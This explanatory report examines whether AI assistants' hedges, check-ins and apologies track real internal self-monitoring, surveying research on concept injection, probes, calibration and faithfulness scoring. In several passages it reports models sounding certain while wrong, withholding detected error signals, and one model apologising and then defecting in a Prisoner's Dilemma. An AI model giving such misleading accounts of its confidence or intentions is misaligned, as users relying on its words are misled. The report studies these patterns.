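# Do an assistant's hedges, check-ins and apologies reflect real self-monitoring?

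## What are self-monitoring cues, and what would make one true?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often sound like a person checking their own work. A self-monitoring cue, or cue for short, is any wording that makes an assistant appear to watch or judge what it is doing.

Suppose a user in Lisbon wants to call a colleague in Denver and asks an assistant to suggest a time. The assistant replies that Denver is "probably" seven hours behind, and asks whether the call has to fall within office hours in both cities. The user says it does. The assistant proposes 4 p.m. in Lisbon, "which is 11 a.m. in Denver". When the user questions the conversion, the assistant's reply begins "Wait, that's wrong, it's 9 a.m." and ends "I apologise for the confusion. I'll double-check time zones from now on."

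The exchange contains all four kinds of cue. "Probably" is a hedge, wording that marks a statement as uncertain. The question about office hours is a check-in, which asks the user whether the assistant has understood or should go on. "Wait, that's wrong" announces a correction. Self-correction means the change from a wrong answer to a right one, which can happen without an announcement. The closing lines are an apology and include a promise.

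Each of these remarks would be informative if it came from a careful colleague. In this exchange, the assistant hedged a correct statement but gave a wrong sum without hedging, so a user who checked only the hedged part would have missed the error. Whether such phrases track anything about the model and whether they lead people to trust the assistant more than its performance warrants are separate empirical questions.

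### Where the phrases come from

Each assistant runs on a language model, a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn a language model into an assistant. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the continuation of books, articles, code and forum conversations. Predicting what people write requires some representation of the people writing, so the model learns to simulate many characters. In post-training, developers feed it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it to make the replies they prefer more likely. On this account, the assistant is one of these characters, which post-training has refined.

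Marks and colleagues apply the account to emotional language. They know of nothing in the post-training of Anthropic's Claude models that would directly reward expressions of distress or joy. They think the phrases probably appear because the model predicts that a human in the Assistant's position would express emotion. An apology could arise the same way, since people in human writing tend to say sorry after making a mistake. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers.

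Post-training can also discourage hedging. People cannot rate every reply, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to score replies in their place. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. Ideally, a reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. Their accuracy at picking out the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. Human raters may also dislike hedging. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) suggests that assistants rarely express uncertainty because they are trained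 to fit this preference.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a "bootstrapping paradox" in teaching models to hedge. After pre-training, models seldom express doubt because most of the text they learned from has an authoritative tone, so developers train them on examples of hedging. But these examples are fixed, while what a model knows differs between models and changes during training. An example that pairs "I don't know" with a fact the model has learned trains the model to express doubt it does not have.

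A phrase may appear because it fits the conversation, because of an internal signal of doubt, or both. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, found signs of such a mixture in experiments where models didn't describe their confidence but had to act on it, by either answering a question or handing it to a teammate. Their choices weakly followed an internal confidence signal and relied heavily on surface signs that a question was hard.

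### Wording, internal signal and behaviour

It helps to distinguish the displayed cue from any internal signal behind it and from what the model does afterwards. The three usually occur together in a conscientious person, but researchers have found them occurring separately in language models.

Behaviour can improve without any cue. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out their working before they answer. They put a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the model's working on school-level maths problems and let the model continue from this inserted text, called a prefill. In one run, a DeepSeek-R1 model followed the false sum to a conclusion of $20, ended its working, and then gave the correct answer of $18. Three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer without correcting the error in their working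 in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected it openly in under 6%. The effect also appeared on newly written problems, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

When Phan and colleagues let the models make their own mistakes, wrong working followed by a right answer made up 1.9% of one model's runs on the school-level problems and less than 1% everywhere else. Models don't always correct planted errors silently, either. Another model in the study, Qwen3-4B, often backtracked openly. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that some models without special training in reasoning fixed the error without comment, while others wrote things like "Wait a minute, let me double-check that".

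A model can apologise without then behaving better. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The experimenters specified how the previous round had gone, let each copy send an apology of up to 30 words, showed both copies the messages, and asked for the next move. After a round in which both had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated about 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% of the time if it had not. When one copy had cooperated and the other had defected, and they were given no earlier history, both apologised and then defected in all 30 trials. The models chose when to apologise, so the apologies may not have caused the defections. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the opposite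 pattern after mutual defection, cooperating more often if it had apologised.

Doubt, or something like it, can also go unspoken. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) recorded models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes on the way to each word, while the models worked through maths problems. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the final answer would be wrong. For a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one in the correct order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

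Some of the probe's success could come from detecting hard problems, so Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The probe still gave wrong attempts higher error scores in four of the five models they compared, by a moderate margin in three and a slight one in the fourth. The fifth, a small DeepSeek-R1 model trained for reasoning, showed no significant difference, but it had only 14 problems with both right and wrong attempts. More importantly, a probe shows what a researcher can read from the network, which the network itself may not use. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to improve answers, and none helped much. Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy by three percentage points, while asking it to revise only the answers that were actually wrong raised accuracy by one point.

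### Monitoring and control

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided a thinking system into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of the task. Monitoring is information flowing up to the meta-level, and control is the meta-level changing what happens below. Either can work without the other, like the listening and speaking ends of a telephone handset. Nelson and Narens also sketched a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. The signal in Yuan and colleagues' experiments roughly fits this description. Internal monitoring in the full sense requires a process inside the AI model that registers uncertainty, error or some other state and can influence what the model does next.

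Human self-monitoring can also be inaccurate. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment where college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, then recalled 49% of the items. They respond by treating introspective reports as data to explain, much as a specialist in optics studies both a telescope's valid output and its distortions. It makes sense to treat an assistant's cues the same way.

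In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) applied the framework to 20 models. The models had to choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer they gave, and Cacioli measured how much more often they withdrew wrong answers than right ones. Four Gemini models kept nearly everything. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although almost all of them were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most selective, with a gap of 39 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 had a gap of 28. But on a separate task that let models ask for a hint before answering, both answered directly 98.6% of the time.

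Cacioli takes this as evidence that monitoring after the fact and regulation beforehand can occur independently. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation. An answer given with a hint earned half credit, so answering directly had a higher expected score whenever the chance of being right was above one half, and both models scored well on the task. A model that never asks for help may be failing to act on its doubts, or it may have weighed the odds correctly, and an observer cannot distinguish the two from the rate of asking alone.

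### Trust, reliance and two kinds of accuracy

This report also covers what people do with a cue. Trust is an attitude towards the assistant, and reliance is acting on its output. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) makes the same distinction. According to the review *Trust in automation* (2004), trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. Most people are in that position with a language model.

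People's trust in a model can be a loose guide to how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets a model's claims beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model when they used the interface, but their measured reliance did not change significantly, though a study this small could have missed a modest change. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) showed low trust in AI but high reliance on it, and high trust in human experts but low reliance on them. They found the experts more credible and the AI socially easier to approach. Higher trust ratings after an apology are therefore not enough to show that people act differently on the next answer.

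How far people should rely on an assistant depends on how well its expressed confidence matches its results, which can mean two things. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

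Suppose that model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A user with time to check 50 answers can't tell which are more likely to be wrong, and will catch about 20 errors. A second model also gets 40 wrong, but it labels 50 answers "90% sure", of which 45 are right, and the other 50 "30% sure", of which 15 are right. It is just as well calibrated as the first, but a user who checks the 50 less confident answers catches 35 errors. Its AUROC is about 0.81, against 0.5 for the first model.

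A model can also discriminate well while being badly calibrated. If the second model wrote "99%" and "85%" on the same two groups, the ranking would be just as useful, but the numbers would be badly misleading. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) states that poor calibration makes a user misinterpret a confidence score, while a score with no discrimination gives the user no information.

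Real systems fall in between. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that withheld its least confident answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also have to discard 52% of its correct answers.

### Two tests for a cue

A cue deserves belief only if it carries information about the model and people respond to it in proportion to that information.

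A cue is informative only if something worth knowing is more likely when the cue appears than when it doesn't. Answers with a hedge should be wrong more often than answers without one. Check-ins should appear when the request is unclear, and "wait, that's wrong" should follow a real error and lead to a right answer. After promising to double-check, the assistant should make fewer mistakes of the same sort. The cue should also predict what it conveys. Mistral's apologies after mutual defection were informative, but they predicted less cooperation, when an apology conveys the opposite.

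A hedge can also describe the model accurately without indicating whether its answer is correct. Researchers estimate a model's intrinsic confidence by sampling its answer repeatedly and checking how consistent the samples are. For Yona and colleagues, an honest "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time could therefore honestly say it is confident.

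A cue can also help the user without any self-monitoring behind it. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare. Such hedges would often be useful, since models make more mistakes about rare things, but they would reflect the question rather than anything the model had detected about itself. They would also be missing when the model is wrong about a familiar subject, which is where a user might need them most. Telling whether a cue reflects self-monitoring takes an experiment that changes the model's internal state, or one that compares the cue with what an outsider could have guessed from the question.

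Proportion concerns how much people change their behaviour in response to a cue. Suppose hedged answers are right 60% of the time and unhedged ones 90%. A user who checks the hedged answers more often is responding sensibly, while one who ignores the hedges loses useful information. A third user decides that an assistant so frank about its doubts must be reliable the rest of the time, and stops checking the unhedged answers, even though one in ten is wrong. That trust is unwarranted because it goes beyond what the hedges indicate about accuracy. The right amount of checking also depends on the stakes, since a one-in-ten chance of error is tolerable in a film recommendation but not in a drug dose. If errors are as frequent after an apology as before it, the proportionate response is to rely on the assistant no more than before.

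## Can language models detect and report their own internal states?

When an assistant says "I'm not sure", nobody in the conversation knows what state the model was in, so they can't check the remark against it. Introspection here means a report about an internal state that is accurate because the state caused it. To test for introspection, a researcher has to know the state independently of what the model says.

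An early approach used a second model as an outside observer. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained another to predict the first model's answers. The first model's predictions were more accurate. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could do this by working out the answer it would give and reading the property off that answer, a possibility Binder and colleagues also acknowledged. A model that rehearses its behaviour in this way doesn't need to inspect its internal states.

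### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly by putting a known state into a model and checking whether the model reported it. The method, concept injection, relies on the fact that a direction in the space of a model's hidden states (activations) can represent a concept.

To find a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. The resulting vector roughly captures what is specific to bread. In a new conversation, Lindsey added this vector to the activations at one layer, or stage, of the model's computation. This changes the original activation *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the vector and *α* is the chosen strength. It doesn't change the text of the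 conversation, which never mentions bread.

The researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and contained a yes before any mention of that concept. The order matters because a strong injection of "bread", for example, makes a model talk about bread whether or not it detects the injection, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words.

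Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Most other Claude models did worse. The versions available to customers gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often, so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the result.

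Opus 4.1 usually missed weak injections, and strong ones overwhelmed it. For example, with "dust" injected strongly, it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. With "ocean" injected, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had changed what the model wrote, even though the model reported detecting nothing.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an everyday apology. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When the next message asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. It did so less often if Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector while it was reading the sentence, and it sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect,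 and injecting "bread" after the answer did not have this effect. Whether the model disowned the word therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on how odd the transcript looked.

Lindsey counts a self-description as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: it depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may only be repeating what it learned in training.
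- Internality: the influence runs inside the network and does not pass through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about the state, such as "I have a thought about love", and does not merely have an impulse to say "love".

The injection experiment addresses the first three fairly directly, but the evidence for the fourth is indirect. An impulse to say "bread" would not by itself produce the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought", so Lindsey reasons that some further step must turn the disturbance into a report about it.

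### The dispute over what counts

Singh and colleagues think this evidence falls short of introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires privileged access and second-order computation. A report shows privileged access if it depends on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. It shows second-order computation if it comes from a representation of another representation, such as "my normal state was altered", and not just from the processing that any task requires.

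Singh and colleagues first applied the privileged access condition to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had measured a model's hidden states as it read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. Ji-An and colleagues sorted the descriptions into two classes according to those states, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Success seemed to show that the model could read its own states. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the network has processed it in context, and the classifier matched or beat the model. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common class.

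They found the same problem in a test of whether models could report the strength of their own "beliefs" when a prompt contradicted what they knew. The model had to assign each case to one of three classes. For one of the two beliefs tested in Google's Gemma 3 27B, a classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model. Neither experiment shows that the model lacked access to its internal states, but it could have done as well without that access.

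Concept injection avoids this problem, since the text is identical with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues object that every trial in Lindsey's experiment was either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual here" were true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations unchanged and fills the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi".

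Singh and colleagues tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Four of them often mistook the manipulated prompt for an injection. Gemma 3 27B reported 11% of the real injections, gave no false alarms on normal trials, and reported an injection in 49% of gaslight trials. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-72B, hardly ever reported any intervention, so it did not reproduce Lindsey's effect. When they added "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer, the models still failed to distinguish it reliably from injection.

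This weakens the claim that models detect injections as such, though it may not carry over to Claude. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's models, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations. The injections also differed in depth. Detection in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was most accurate with the vector at layer 2, close to the input, while Lindsey's injections worked best two thirds of the way through the model. A vector added at layer 2 passes through almost the whole network, much as a word in the prompt does, so some confusion between the two is likely.

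With one wording of the three-way question, Llama 3.1 70B's answers carried some information about what had happened, though too little to identify the source. It labeled 40% of the injected trials as injections and 38% as prompt manipulations, but labeled only 17% of the gaslight trials as injections.

Singh and colleagues add that even a model that passed their three-way test might not be introspecting. A program could detect injections well by printing "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grew too large, without representing anything as its own state. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They count detecting a change inside the network as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words.

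Part of this disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues argue against a dedicated capacity for inspecting one's own states, and they grant that Lindsey defined introspection in functional terms. How specific the underlying signal is matters more to a user deciding whether to believe a hedge. If a model detects only that something is odd, an unusual but easy question could prompt the same expression of doubt as a likely mistake.

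### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

Other experiments also suggest that the signal is unspecific. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama's highest rates were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the 80 trials without one.

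When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, everyday words with no apparent connection to the injected concept. A mechanism with access to the content of the injection should produce wrong guesses that are close in meaning, such as "river" for "ocean".

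Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was at a later layer. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. The model seems to first register a disturbance and then guess at its content, with the continuing injection gradually pushing it towards the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour after the fact.

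Yes-or-no questions remain a weak point of these tests. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) lists the shift towards "yes" answers as a known confound, and Lederman and Mahowald found many examples of it. At one layer and strength where Qwen did well, it also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald still see a real effect at the layers where Qwen reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims. However, a "yes" alone from a model under injection is clearly poor evidence of introspection.

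### How a disturbance becomes a report

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) notes that asking a model where a change occurred is a stricter test than asking whether one did, because a tendency to say yes does not help the model pick the right place. Zou and colleagues (September 2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled words. They either injected a concept at one of the words or did nothing, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to draw inferences from.

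Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3-4B found the right position in 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. Random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain this accuracy. Writing the concept into the text without injecting it also left accuracy low. This answers part of Singh and colleagues' objection, although a stray word is a milder manipulation than a prompt full of obsessions.

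The scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary round. Llama also gave false alarms, naming a position in 37% of the trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible by swapping the outputs of selected attention heads between runs with and without an injection. Attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. Thirty-two "gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the gate heads received signals from an injection at one word and the router heads from an injection at another, the models named the router's word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's word in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads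 to their normal state suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the location.

A model can contain information about a disturbance and still answer "none". Lederman and Mahowald saw signs of this in trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the injection often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no", but later layers suppressed the "yes". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally denied that anyone had tampered with its earlier context. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

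Post-training appears to shape both a model's ability to report its internal states and its reluctance to do so. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, found that Gemma 3 27B before post-training reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The post-trained version gave no false alarms, but at a modest injection strength it detected only 10.8% of injections. Removing the internal direction that drives the model's refusals raised the detection rate to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suspect that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which suppresses correct reports along with false ones. If so, developers can change how often a model reports on itself without changing what it registers.

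### Asking for a number

Researchers and companies often ask a model to rate its own state on a scale. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) examined whether such ratings measure anything, using eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They trained probes to read each state from the model's activations and followed every model through 100 ten-turn conversations. After each turn, they asked the model questions such as how happy it was from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it would not affect the rest of the conversation.

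The ratings responded to the internal state, which is evidence of grounding. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points between the two extremes.

The ratings were poor measurements of the models' states. The probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell over the conversation, while the models' ratings of the same states rose. Even in the combinations where rating and probe agreed significantly, the state before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating, compared with 13.6% for the state after it. The question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. A user who asks "how confident are you?" may therefore get a report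 on a state that the question helped to create, although Martorell and Bianchi tested moods, not confidence in an answer.

The ratings were also not specific to the state being rated, and larger models did no better. A rating was most closely associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and it changed little when the model was asked about the user's state instead of its own.

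A state can also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pain state that changed a model's behaviour and remained readable at the point where the model formed its answer. Even when asked while the state was present, the model reported it no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Training could teach the model to name the state without error, so the missing reports were not due to inability.

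### Letting models decline a question

Animal researchers can test for uncertainty without self-reports. They let a monkey skip trials and check whether it skips the ones it would get wrong. Ackerman adapted this idea in the Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate. The model first sees how the teammate performed on 50 questions, and its goal is to get the team as many right answers as possible.

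A model could delegate well just by spotting questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, question length and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The resulting partial correlation measures how closely the model's choices follow its own chance of success after these controls, with 1 as the maximum.

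Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation between a model's choices and its earlier success on the same questions was 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation left after the controls. A model whose choices followed its internal confidence could still score badly on this measure if that confidence was a poor guide to the right answer. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with how widely the model had spread its probability over the possible answers, where that information was available. The best model reached nearly 0.5, or about a quarter of the remaining variation.

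Habits from post-training may hide some of the ability. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who had answered every question correctly. But Ackerman cannot rule out that models learned in training which kinds of question they tend to get wrong. A model that has learned it is often wrong about dates could delegate questions about dates without detecting any uncertainty about a particular one.

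A second game is relevant to phrases such as "I realise I was wrong". Ackerman told models, truthfully or not, that their earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing them the earlier answer. To succeed, a model has to predict what it would have answered and avoid it. Because any change of wording can alter an answer, he compared the results with a version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". Several recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies, such as choosing at random, could not explain. Some models that did well at delegating failed at this game, so detecting that an answer is doubtful and predicting what the answer was appear to be separate abilities.

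### From the laboratory to an ordinary "I'm not sure"

Together, the experiments suggest that some models have causal access to some of their internal states and can report or act on them in narrow tests. An assistant's everyday hedges, check-ins and apologies may or may not use that access.

The tests gave models a lot of help. Lindsey told them that injections were possible and asked about them directly. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injected concept. An assistant that remarks on its own uncertainty mid-task has had even less prompting.

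A thought about bread also differs from the state that a hedge describes, which is doubt about a particular answer. An experiment on hedging would have to raise or lower that doubt and see whether the model's wording followed. Without such a test, several other explanations for hedges remain possible. Lindsey mentions earlier work which found that a Claude model's judgement of whether it knows a person or thing runs separately from its retrieval of facts about them. Such a mechanism could produce the hedges about rare subjects that Yona and colleagues warn of, without any check on the answer itself.

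"I realise I was wrong" is even harder to attribute to introspection, because it usually comes after the assistant has written the mistake, and often after the user has objected. Anyone reading the exchange about Lisbon and Denver could have found the wrong sum, and the assistant could have found it the same way, by reading its own output. Under Lindsey's internality criterion, that would not count as introspection. The correction would be just as useful to the user, but it would not be evidence that the model had registered the error when it made it.

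The Claude and GPT models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. Ackerman found that newer models generally did better, and Lindsey's strongest results came from the two newest models tested, so current assistants may have more access to their own states than these studies measured. Better access would still not show that an assistant uses it when it hedges. Evidence for that would be hedges that appear where the assistant's own answers are unstable.

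## Do hedges match the model's own uncertainty?

If a model's hedges reflect its uncertainty, they should appear where its answers are unstable. Researchers can test this from the outside by asking the same question many times and comparing how doubtful the first answer sounds with how often the others differ from it. A match would not prove that the model had monitored anything, since a model that hedges on every obscure subject would also tend to hedge where its answers vary. But if a model's answers to a question vary a lot and its wording is no more doubtful than usual, the wording does not reflect that uncertainty.

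### How researchers score a hedge

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on 16 models and ten sets of questions. To estimate a model's intrinsic confidence in a statement, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and had a second model judge whether each one agreed with the statement. An answer scored 1 if it agreed, 0 if it contradicted the statement and 0.5 if it did neither, and the average score was the model's confidence. Suppose an assistant says that a novel appeared in 1961. If 13 of the 20 answers agree, 5 give another year and 2 mention no year, the model's confidence is (13 + 1) / 20 = 0.7.

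Agreement between samples is only a stand-in for whatever uncertainty exists inside the network. Liu and colleagues tried other estimates in preliminary experiments but dropped them because they matched the models' wording poorly. If this choice affected the results, it probably made the models look better.

The other half of the comparison is decisiveness, the probability a reader would give a statement from its wording alone. A judge model also assigns this score, from 0 to 1. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared such scores with a survey of how people read common hedges. People gave "probably" a median of 0.70, and the judge gave sentences containing it an average of 0.68. For "almost certain" the figures were 0.95 and 0.93, and for "probably not" they were 0.25 and 0.33. The judge was less exact on individual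 texts, where its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings over 800 passages.

The faithfulness of an answer is one minus the average gap between the two measures:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

The sum runs over the *N* statements in the answer. For example, an answer might have two statements. The first sounds 0.9 certain, but the model's confidence in it is 0.5, so the gap is 0.4. The second sounds 0.6 certain and the model's confidence in it is also 0.6, so the gap is 0. The average gap is 0.2, so the answer scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

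Averaging this score over a whole set of questions can be misleading. A model that never hedges, with a confidence of 1.0 on 90 of 100 questions and 0.2 on the rest, would have an average faithfulness of 0.92, although its wording never reflects its uncertainty. The usual remedy is conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts answers into ten equal bands of confidence, averages faithfulness within each band, and then averages the bands. The few uncertain answers then count as much as the many confident ones. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on this measure, because the gap between its wording and its confidence rises evenly from 0 in the most confident band to 1 in the least confident.

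### Where models stand

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues reported that leading models score about 0.5 to 0.7. They described 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording does not depend on its confidence.

That description makes the models look better than they are. It fits a model that always sounds certain, but a model can also ignore its confidence while always sounding unsure. If a model put "probably", which has a decisiveness of 0.7, in front of every answer, its average gap across the ten bands would be 0.29 and its cMFG would be 0.71. With "it's about fifty-fifty" in front of every answer, it would score 0.75. Neither model's hedges would carry any information, yet both would score higher than most real systems. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 therefore does not show that a model hedges the answers it is less sure of.

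In *MetaFaith*, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 when nobody asked them to express uncertainty. They often didn't hedge and sounded almost fully decisive even when very uncertain. The averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several instructions for each set of questions, and the exact wording made little difference. Part of that rise could come from the models hedging more often everywhere. Liu and colleagues also compared average decisiveness with average confidence across instructions and sets of questions. The correlation was significantly positive for only 2 of the 16 models, so the models did not generally sound less sure on the material where their answers varied more.

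The score can also be unreliable when a model's answers fall into only a few of the bands. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues introduced a revised version to correct for this in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), and tested newer models with a prompt designed to improve their hedging. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. GPT-5 scored highest, 0.77, on a test of language understanding and lowest, 0.50, on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often little known. Hedges would be most useful on such subjects, where a user is least likely to spot a mistake.

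### Could a model have its own way of hedging?

All these scores depend on how people read a model's wording. A model might use "perhaps" for answers it almost always repeats and "probably" for answers it repeats less consistently. That would lower its faithfulness score, but someone who had learned this pattern could still work out how sure it was.

Liu and Cohan tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences containing it. This average, which they call marker internal confidence, is in effect what the hedge means when that model uses it. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker. If a model has a consistent private vocabulary, each marker should keep roughly the same average across subjects, and different markers should have different averages.

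Within one set of questions, the averages were fairly stable. Liu and Cohan used averages from one part of a set to predict the model's confidence in new sentences from the same set, and the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16 (0.11 for GPT-5). When they applied averages from one set to a different set, GPT-5's error rose to 0.26.

The figures for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, show how much a word's meaning can vary. PopQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, SciQ contains school science questions, and HaluEval requires the model to judge whether a given answer contains a false claim.

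| Average confidence behind the word | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
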